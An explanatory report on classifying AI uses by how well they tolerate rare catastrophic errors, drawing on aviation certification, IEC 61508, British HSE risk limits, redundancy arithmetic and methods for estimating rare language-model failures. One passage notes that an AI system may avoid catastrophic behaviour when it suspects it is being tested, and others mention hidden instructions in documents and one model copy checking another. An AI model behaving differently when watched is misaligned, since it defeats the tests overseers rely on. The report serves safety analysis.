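# Sorting uses of AI by how well they tolerate rare catastrophic errors

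## What does it mean for a use of AI to tolerate rare catastrophic errors?

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems for a wide range of work, from drafting letters and answering customers to writing software and reading medical scans. All of these systems make mistakes. Developers usually report a system's average accuracy, the share of tasks it does correctly, which counts every error the same. But a misspelt name in a letter slightly embarrasses the sender, while a deleted customer database can put a company out of business. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Anyone deciding where to deploy AI has to choose whether to go by accuracy or by how well the intended use can tolerate the worst errors.

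Severity is how much harm one error does, measured in dollars, injuries or another suitable unit. A tail failure is a rare error that does far more harm than the system's usual errors; the name comes from the tails of a statistical distribution, which hold its extreme and unlikely values. Volume is the number of outputs or actions a system produces, and multiplying it by the error rate gives the number of errors. Tail tolerance is how often a use can suffer its worst plausible error before the harm becomes unacceptable. A better model may fail less often, but it doesn't change the tail tolerance, which is a property of the use.

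*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to average success rates because they don't show whether an AI agent's failures were harmless formatting slips or deleted files. Part of the problem comes from training. Developers typically train a model to do well on average, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this can leave the probability of rare, very harmful behaviour more or less uncontrolled.

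### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose systems A and B each handle a million tasks a day at 99 percent accuracy, so each makes 10,000 errors a day. Each of A's errors costs $5, so A loses $50,000 a day. B makes 9,999 errors a day that cost $5 each and one that costs $10 million, so it loses about $10.05 million a day, roughly 200 times as much as A.

Suppose engineers improve B by removing 9,000 of the 5-dollar errors. Accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, but the daily loss falls by only 45,000 dollars, less than half of one percent. If they instead remove just the 10-million-dollar error, accuracy rises from 99 to 99.0001 percent and the loss falls by 99.5 percent.

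A and B differ in expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, which is 5 cents a task for A and about 10 dollars a task for B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this technical sense of "risk", as probability times severity, to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The US standards agency NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) likewise defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

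### The tolerable rate

How rare does a tail failure have to be? Let n be the number of tasks in some period, p the probability that any one task ends in the failure, and L its severity. On average there will be np failures in the period, doing npL of harm. If H is the most harm that is acceptable in the period, then npL must not exceed H, and the highest tolerable rate is

p = H / (nL).

Say B's owner will accept losses of 50,000 dollars a day from tail failures, on top of the ordinary errors. Then p = 50,000 / (1,000,000 × 10,000,000), which is 5 in a billion, or one task in 200 million. At a million tasks a day, that allows one tail failure every 200 days, but B has one every day.

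If volume grows a thousandfold, to a billion tasks a day, while H and L stay the same, the tolerable rate falls to one failure in 200 billion tasks. If the owner had reduced B to one failure in 200 million tasks before expanding, the same model would now produce five tail failures a day, losing $50 million daily. The use can still tolerate only one failure every 200 days, because that limit is H / L and does not depend on volume, so each task has to be a thousand times safer.

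Some AI systems are used so much that even very rare failures can be expected. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. If each of them sent one message a week, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur about once a week. Poole and Mackworth note in the textbook section *Deploying AI* that a self-driving car is unlikely to meet any particular strange object on the road, but that with millions of cars, one very probably will. The chance of at least one failure in n independent tasks, each with failure probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 63 percent over a million tasks and 99.995 percent over ten million.

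A fair objection to holding H fixed while volume grows is that a thousand times as many tasks presumably brings roughly a thousand times the benefit, and people accept more total harm from an activity when there is more of it, as they do with driving. If H grows in proportion to n, n cancels out and the tolerable rate depends only on the acceptable harm per task. Aviation regulators reason this way when they set targets per flight hour. Which version is right seems to depend on who bears the harm. A single user cares about the risk per task, while an insurer, or a government that pays for all the harm, cares about the harm per year.

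Somebody also has to choose H, because the formula doesn't determine it. NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance for risk, which it calls "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". One possible reference point is the human baseline, meaning the rate and severity of errors when people do the same task without the AI. If the clerks who used to do B's work caused a 10-million-dollar loss every 100 days, a system that caused one every 200 days would be an improvement. The comparison has to cover severity as well as frequency. Clerks who got only 95 percent of tasks right, but never made an error costing more than 5 dollars, would lose 250,000 dollars a day, a fortieth of what B loses. NIST wants baselines of this kind but warns that they are hard to develop, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

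The formula also assumes that losses average out over time, and sometimes they don't. A firm with $5 million in the bank cannot spread a $10 million loss over 200 days; it goes bankrupt on the day of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with lives, comparing a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who goes strictly by expected value must choose to risk the fifty, but many people would think it reasonable to refuse. In the most extreme case, the Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur, which amounts to setting H at zero, so that no rate above zero is tolerable.

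### What makes a use more or less tolerant

Severity matters most, and people easily understate it. Rabanser and colleagues grade an agent's violations as low, medium or high and score them 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. That may do for comparing models on a benchmark. In the example above, B's worst error costs two million times as much as its usual one, and no four-to-one scale can show that. (They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, precisely because averaging would hide a system that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.)

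Reversibility is whether, and at what cost, someone can undo the effect of an error, and it affects L. If B's 10-million-dollar error is a mistaken bank transfer, and the bank can always recall it for 2,000 dollars in fees and staff time, then L is 2,000 and the tolerable rate rises from one task in 200 million to one in 40,000. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the idea to harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its criteria for choosing which dangerous capabilities to track most closely is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable".

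Most errors are reversible only for a while, so it matters how soon somebody notices them. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Formally, let ρ be the largest difference one decision can make to the outcome, and let k measure the delay before correction, as the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what happened. The stakes are low when ρk, the most damage the system can do in that time, is small compared with the total value at stake.

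This is probably the most exact answer available to when average performance is good enough, but a use whose errors are all small meets it only if someone is watching. System A's errors never cost more than 5 dollars each. If an update makes every task go wrong and the owner notices within a day, the loss is at most 5 million dollars. If nobody notices for 60 days, the loss can reach 300 million, thirty times B's worst error. Christiano also worries that things can deteriorate badly through thousands of small changes, each too obscure for people to understand.

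It also matters who bears the harm. An operator has much less reason to choose H carefully when its errors harm strangers than when it bears the harm itself, and NIST notes that the people a system harms are not always the people who use it. Expected loss doesn't measure how harm is spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example: exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death results in 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance results in 1.0, so minimizing expected deaths means putting the 90 percent risk on one person. The entry suggests also asking whether people accept a risk and whether they get something in exchange, as drivers do when they expose one another to the same danger. A trader who hands a portfolio to an AI system has knowingly accepted the risk of rare catastrophic failures, unlike a patient whose clinic adopts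 one without telling them.

Copies of a model can also fail together because they share the same faults. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several copies or safeguards at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but a single fire can destroy them all if they are in the same factory hall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising in 2021 the concern that when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

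Correlation between failures does not by itself change expected loss. If 1,000 hospitals each run a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a failure that costs a million dollars, the total expected loss is a million dollars a year, whether or not the failures are linked. When the failures are unrelated, about one hospital fails in a typical year and its neighbours take the patients. If all the hospitals share one fault, they all fail on the same day, once in a thousand years on average, and no neighbour can help. That makes the joint failure worse than a thousand separate ones, and L has to include the additional loss.

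Buying models from different suppliers gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong option, and exam questions differ greatly from hospital work, but the finding is still evidence against treating two suppliers as two independent safeguards.

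Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the common objections to using one algorithm across a whole field fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. Raghavan himself helped to formalise the concern. They doubt, for instance, that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. The hospitals' worry is different, because it depends on whether simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures spread out.

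### Domain, use and action

People who speak of "high-stakes AI" may be sorting domains, uses or actions. A domain is a field, such as medicine. A use is a job within a field, such as drafting a letter to a patient. An action is a single step, such as deleting a patient's record. The founder's claim that AI friends can launch faster than AI doctors compares whole classes of product, which is close to comparing domains.

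Domains are easy to name, but they are poor predictors of how severe an error will be. Poole and Mackworth observe that the same diagnostic program may be low-stakes when it reminds doctors of possibilities they might have forgotten, and high-stakes when they rely on it. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction based on autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. In *AI Use Taxonomy*, Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024) go further, leaving out the domain and classifying AI by what the person and the system do together.

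Sorting by individual action is finer still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps by which an AI agent runs code, sends a message or changes a file. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a company could in principle require human approval for those and let the rest through. The figures are estimates because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls.

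However, actions are hard to judge one at a time. Anthropic analysed each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. An agent that opens ten thousand patients' records and copies each to an outside address has caused a serious breach, even though each step might pass as routine.

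## How do aviation and other safety-critical industries set acceptable failure rates?

In aircraft too, faults that look harmless one at a time can combine to cause a crash. Engineers therefore start by listing the dangerous states an aircraft could get into, such as losing all electrical power in flight, which they call failure conditions. They judge how bad each one would be, then work out how often any combination of faults could produce it.

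### Severity classes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is a guide for manufacturers, who have to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The guide sorts failures into five classes of severity.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
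| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

After "minor", each more severe class has a limit a hundred times stricter than the one before it. If each class also did about a hundred times as much harm as the one before, the expected harm per flight hour would be the same in all of them. The limits would then fit the formula p = H / (nL), with the acceptable harm H growing in proportion to the hours flown. They fit only roughly because the classes are so broad that a failure that kills two people and one that kills three hundred both count as catastrophic.

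In aviation, a low-stakes system such as seat-back entertainment has no reliability target. But the manufacturer still has to show that the system, working or broken, cannot start a fire, give passengers an electric shock or interfere with equipment that matters for safety.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. British regulators arrived at the figure by dividing up a much larger one while they were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they began with the accident record of the 1960s, which was about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10 percent of these, and reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Then they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic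 failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The regulators took the last step for convenience, because without it nobody could tell whether a design met the limit until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European version of the guidance, describes the figure of a hundred conditions as chosen "arbitrarily". If the regulators had assumed a thousand, the target would be one in 10 billion. The target has lasted nonetheless, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator plans to apply it to electric aircraft that will carry passengers over crowded areas.

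Taken alone, the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less strict than it sounds. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring over the fleet's life, and a hundred such conditions would cause about nine crashes on average. The FAA stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

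Another of those rules, which probably matters more for AI, is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. If a valve's failure would crash the aircraft, the manufacturer normally has to change the design, even if it calculates that the valve will fail only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for one. A calculated rate below one in a billion is also not enough if service history indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen.

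### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and machine makers use a more general standard, IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and electronic safety equipment, including software, and applies to each safety function separately, meaning each specific protective job. The introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must switch off and a brake must stop the blade within one second. How reliable this function must be depends on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people lift the cover. Engineers express the required reliability as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The blade guard needs level 2.

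| Level | Chance of failure each time someone or something needs it | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

IEC (1997) set out these ranges in the final draft of the standard's first part, and a glossary from the software company itemis still gives them. The middle column is for equipment that needs to act no more than once a year, as the testing company Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains. An emergency shutdown system might be an example. The right-hand column is for equipment that acts more often or must work continuously to keep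 something safe. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists furnace burner controls and electronic aircraft flight controls as examples of continuous operation.

For equipment with one demand a year, the two columns give about the same failure rate. A function that fails once in 1,000 demands fails about once in 1,000 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that fails once in 10 million hours fails about once in 1,140 years.

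Using the wrong column for a busy system can hide a very high failure rate. An AI filter that blocks dangerous commands might miss only one in 100,000, which is the lowest failure rate per demand that the standard allows anyone to claim. But if the filter meets 100 dangerous commands an hour, it lets one through about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks, which is 100 times the maximum rate for even level 1.

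IEC also doesn't let anyone claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours for a single system, because it considered those the lowest rates a relatively complex system could achieve. It accepts that engineers can calculate whether hardware meets the target, because hardware wears out and breaks at rates they can measure. It doesn't accept this for mistakes in the specification or the software, which cause a failure every time the triggering conditions come up, because nobody knows in advance how often that will be. For these mistakes, the standard relies on precautions and judgement during development, which become more demanding at higher levels. A high level for a piece of software is therefore better evidence of how carefully people built it than of how often it fails.

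### Three regions of risk

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks mainly by one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year. HSE considers a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for nothing further unless a reasonable improvement is available. Risks between these limits are tolerable when people accept them for benefits such as jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, provided the operator keeps the risks as low as reasonably practicable.

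That condition requires more than meeting a fixed tolerance for harm. A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, the owner of system B accepts one $10 million loss every 200 days. If a confirmation screen costing $1,000 a day would halve those losses, it would prevent an average of $25,000 in losses a day. HSE's rule would require the owner to add the screen, even though B already meets its target. For risks in the unacceptable region, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, requires operators to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

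The upper limits seldom affect decisions. Even in construction, the yearly death rate in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438, which is below the upper limit, and HSE often acts on risks far lower than the limits. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took strict action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants to bear the risk.

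Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its likelihood is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of being killed by it. That amounts to an average of 0.1 deaths a year, or one accident every 500 years if every accident killed exactly 50 people. Each neighbour's risk would be right at the limit for individuals, but accidents of that size would be ten times as frequent as the separate limit allows. The separate limit is one way to account for reluctance to risk fifty lives at once, which an expected-value calculation leaves out.

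For AI products with very many users, limits on individual risk are probably too generous on their own. If a chatbot had 100 million users and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it, every user's risk would be broadly acceptable, but about 100 users would die every year. HSE notes that the total risk across a population can be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low.

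### Why redundancy disappoints

One failure in a billion hours is hard to achieve with any single part, so engineers add backups. Suppose a safety channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and a designer installs two, either of which is enough. Both fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent, but more often if some are common-cause failures. Let p be the failure probability of each channel and β the fraction of its failures that also take out the other. Then

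P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 percent, the shared part is 1 in 10,000 and the independent part is less than 1 in a million. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the designer hoped. If the same causes disable every channel, using three or even ten channels hardly changes this, because extra channels reduce only the independent part, which was already tiny. Reducing β to 1 percent helps much more, lowering the rate to about 1 in 91,000. Engineers routinely make such calculations for hardware, and IEC (2010) includes a method for them in part 6 of the standard.

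Suppose a company has one copy of a model prepare payments and another copy check them, and each copy goes wrong once in 1,000 payments. If the copies shared a tenth of their failures (β = 0.1), a bad payment would get through once in 10,000. A tenth seems optimistic for two copies with the same training and weaknesses. If they shared half, the checker would only halve the error rate, to about one in 2,000. β need not be close to 1, because giving the checker different instructions may help, and spotting an error may be easier than avoiding one. Kim and colleagues found that language models agreed 60 percent of the time, but that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of β.

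The IEC has strict conditions for treating two systems as independent. The systems must be physically separate and use completely different approaches and different types of equipment. They may not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any part or service, such as a power supply, whose failure would endanger both. Two copies of one model fail at least the conditions on approach and equipment, though a company could still try to show by analysis that their failures are independent enough. The FAA similarly counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. If a wrong payment could ruin the company, then without such evidence the second copy would not count as a safeguard by aviation's standard, and the design would be unacceptable however rarely the model erred. A payment limit enforced by the bank's ordinary software would be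 a much better second safeguard, since it doesn't depend on whether either copy processed the invoice correctly.

A human checker is also different from a model, but engineers don't assume people are very reliable. In its guidance on control systems, HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to take the right action at 1 in 10 in a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 at best. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors.

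### Sorting whole industries

All of these schemes sort failures or functions, but the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted whole industries in *Normal Accidents* (1984), using two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack for recovery. Perrow classed nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled, and most manufacturing as neither. He classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities as complex but loosely coupled.

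Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because designers cannot foresee every combination of small faults and operators have no time to work out what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. Perrow therefore proposed sorting technologies much as this report sorts uses of AI, by weighing how catastrophic they could be against what society would lose without them. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power but keep and improve air travel.

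In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (2005), the physician and safety researcher René Amalberti and his colleagues Auroy and Berwick compared industries by their actual rates of serious accidents and asked what keeps medicine from becoming as safe as civil aviation or nuclear power. They doubted that hospitals could simply copy those industries' methods. The barriers they named include the need for simplification and the need for senior leaders to settle conflicts over safety.

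The two sortings disagree about aviation and nuclear power. Perrow counted both among the systems where accidents are unavoidable, while Amalberti and colleagues treated them as models of safety. Both can be right, since an unavoidable accident can still be very rare, but the two industries' safety records are a strong reason not to read Perrow's categories as predictions of how often accidents will happen. Accident rates are also a limited guide to deploying AI. They measure how well an industry avoids disasters, and aviation avoids them so well partly because it can tolerate so few. A new use of AI also has no record from which to calculate a rate.

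Whole industries are also too broad to sort by how well they tolerate errors. Amalberti and colleagues list the wide range of risk among medical specialties as one of health care's special problems. Perrow's two properties are more useful when applied to a single use. An agent that pays invoices the moment they arrive is tightly coupled to the company's bank account. Holding its payments overnight so that someone can cancel them loosens the coupling without changing the model.

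### What carries over to AI

The Concorde derivation is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a bank's clerks send a ruinous payment once in 10 million transfers, and misread invoices cause a tenth of those payments. For an AI system to read invoices no worse than the clerks, the bank can allow it one ruinous misreading in 100 million transfers. If there are ten ways to misread an invoice that badly, the bank can limit each to one in a billion transfers.

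Aircraft engineers can list an aircraft's functions, work out what happens when each one fails, and trace the causes down to parts such as pumps and sensors, whose failure modes they largely know. Nobody can yet produce a comparable list of causes for a language model's failures. A model might misread an invoice because of an odd layout, a hidden instruction in the text or something nobody has thought of. The difference is partly one of degree, since the IEC concedes that engineers cannot fully determine every failure mode of complex electronic systems either, and the FAA warns that even data on component failures are rarely precise. But people can check conventional software's code against a written specification, while much of what a language model does comes from its training, with no line of code to inspect.

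AI systems are also used under less stable conditions than aircraft. An airliner has approved limits on speed, altitude and weather, and manufacturers test equipment against standard ranges of temperature and vibration. But users can type anything into a general chatbot. A narrow use of AI, such as reading one supplier's invoices in a single format, can come closer to aviation's stable conditions.

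Applying the design rules requires much less knowledge of the model. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear and automotive practice to measure agent reliability, but a company can adopt the rule against catastrophic single failures without measuring anything about the model. It can assume that the model will eventually do the worst thing its permissions allow, then restrict those permissions until the company could tolerate the result. IEC's rule for equipment with several jobs is just as easy to apply. If the jobs are not sufficiently independent, the whole system has to meet the standard for the most demanding job. An assistant that summarises meetings and can also delete customer records would need to meet the standard for deleting records, unless the company separates the two jobs.

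The FAA also has a procedure for new kinds of equipment that lack good data. The manufacturer starts with extra precautions and uses experience in service to justify relaxing them, for example by inspecting a part less often. An AI company could likewise start with low payment limits and raise them as its record grows. The FAA accepts experience with another system only if the manufacturer shows that the two are similar and allows for differences in how people use them. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to show that the old model's record still applies to the new one.

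## Can rare catastrophic failures be measured before a model is released?

A new model has no record in service, so before release its developer can judge it only by test results. The obvious test is to run the model on many typical tasks and count the catastrophic failures. Usually there are none, and how much that shows depends mostly on the number of tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on a fraction p of tasks. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 percent upper bound on p, statisticians find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

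(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a catastrophic failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 300,000 catastrophic failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that.

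By the same rule, supporting a target rate p takes 3/p clean tests. Showing that system B meets its target of one $10 million error in 200 million tasks would take 600 million clean tests, or 600 days of its full workload. If the bank can recall mistaken transfers, the target is one in 40,000, and 120,000 clean tests would be enough, or about three hours of B's workload. Making an error reversible can therefore raise the tolerable rate enough for a company to check it before release.

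The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the tasks that users will bring and someone recognises every failure. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The model also has to behave the same way in tests as in use, but the Alignment Research Center warns that an intelligent system may avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects that it is in training. More tests of the same kind would reveal very little about such a model.

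### Why engineers gave up on testing for one in a billion

By the rule of three, showing that a flight control program meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered possible ways around it, including having separate teams write several versions of a program and having the versions vote on each output. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but they pointed out that confirming that independence would take about as much testing as confirming the reliability directly.

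Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after seeing it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

On its own, a record without failures gives only even odds that the next stretch of the same length will also be free of failures. A model that has passed 10,000 tests therefore has even odds of getting through the next 10,000 queries, which take less than a second at a billion queries a day. Other evidence, such as a good record for similar systems, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could ever justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

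Language models are cheaper to test than flight software. If a test query cost a tenth of a cent, 3 billion of them would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. It would probably be harder to find 3 billion distinct, realistic queries and then judge the answers. People can't read that many answers, so another model would have to judge them, and its own rare errors would limit what the test could show.

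### Hundreds of millions of miles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem in AI. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take them 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles.

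RAND's estimate of twelve years assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, and fleets are now much larger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles with no human driver in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. But at the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the data could show very little about deaths alone. By September 2025, eight months after the study period ended, Waymo had reached 127 million driverless miles. At the pace of those eight months, it would pass RAND's 275 million miles early in 2027, or sooner if the fleet kept growing.

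So fleet data can answer questions that seemed impossible to answer in 2016, starting with the one about injuries. But Waymo collected these miles on public roads with passengers aboard, and a developer can learn about failures this way only if the early ones are bearable. A bad car crash kills a few people. If a use's first failure would bankrupt the company or kill thousands, its developer can't gather evidence this way.

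### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to turn up by chance. They deliberately oversample the inputs most likely to cause a failure, then give those failures less weight to correct for the oversampling. If a dangerous input turns up 10,000 times as often in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure it causes counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

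*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to measure rare failures in three very small language models. A "failure" here was harmless and meant only that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) was a chosen target. Wu and Hilton picked targets that the models produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and found the true rates by brute force. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would rarely have seen a target. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that extrapolated from the numbers inside the network, and both did better than plain sampling.

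Real failures are harder to search for. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token, whereas the behaviour that worries people involves long answers or a series of actions. The post also describes a case in which searching fails completely. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from, finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, even though such inputs may exist.

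Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches for the rarest targets often find nothing and so give an estimate of zero, which looks like good news. Their method approaches a rare event in stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive steps with a 1-in-10 chance each. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best of Wu and Hilton's methods based on model internals for two of three small models, and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. For a use with little tolerance for rare catastrophic errors, an estimator that tends to overestimate is probably better, even if it is less accurate.

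Causing many severe failures on purpose during an evaluation may itself do harm, for instance if the system being tested is an agent with access to real accounts.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures how close each test came to a failure, so testers don't need to observe one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. The method has five steps.

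1. Collect test queries of the kind that users will send.
2. For each query, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has p = 0.001.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but on a scale where the highest values tend to fall on a straight line.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. Among 1,000 queries, the top score is roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, the second a 2-in-1,000 score, and so on. Fit a line to the ten points.
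5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability. The result is a forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, and the worst query in 1,000 gets one in every 100 tries. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If this trend holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. A developer could then predict, without having received a single harmful answer, that the worst query in 10,000 would get one about once in 22 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 8.

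Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to predict floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on their scale.

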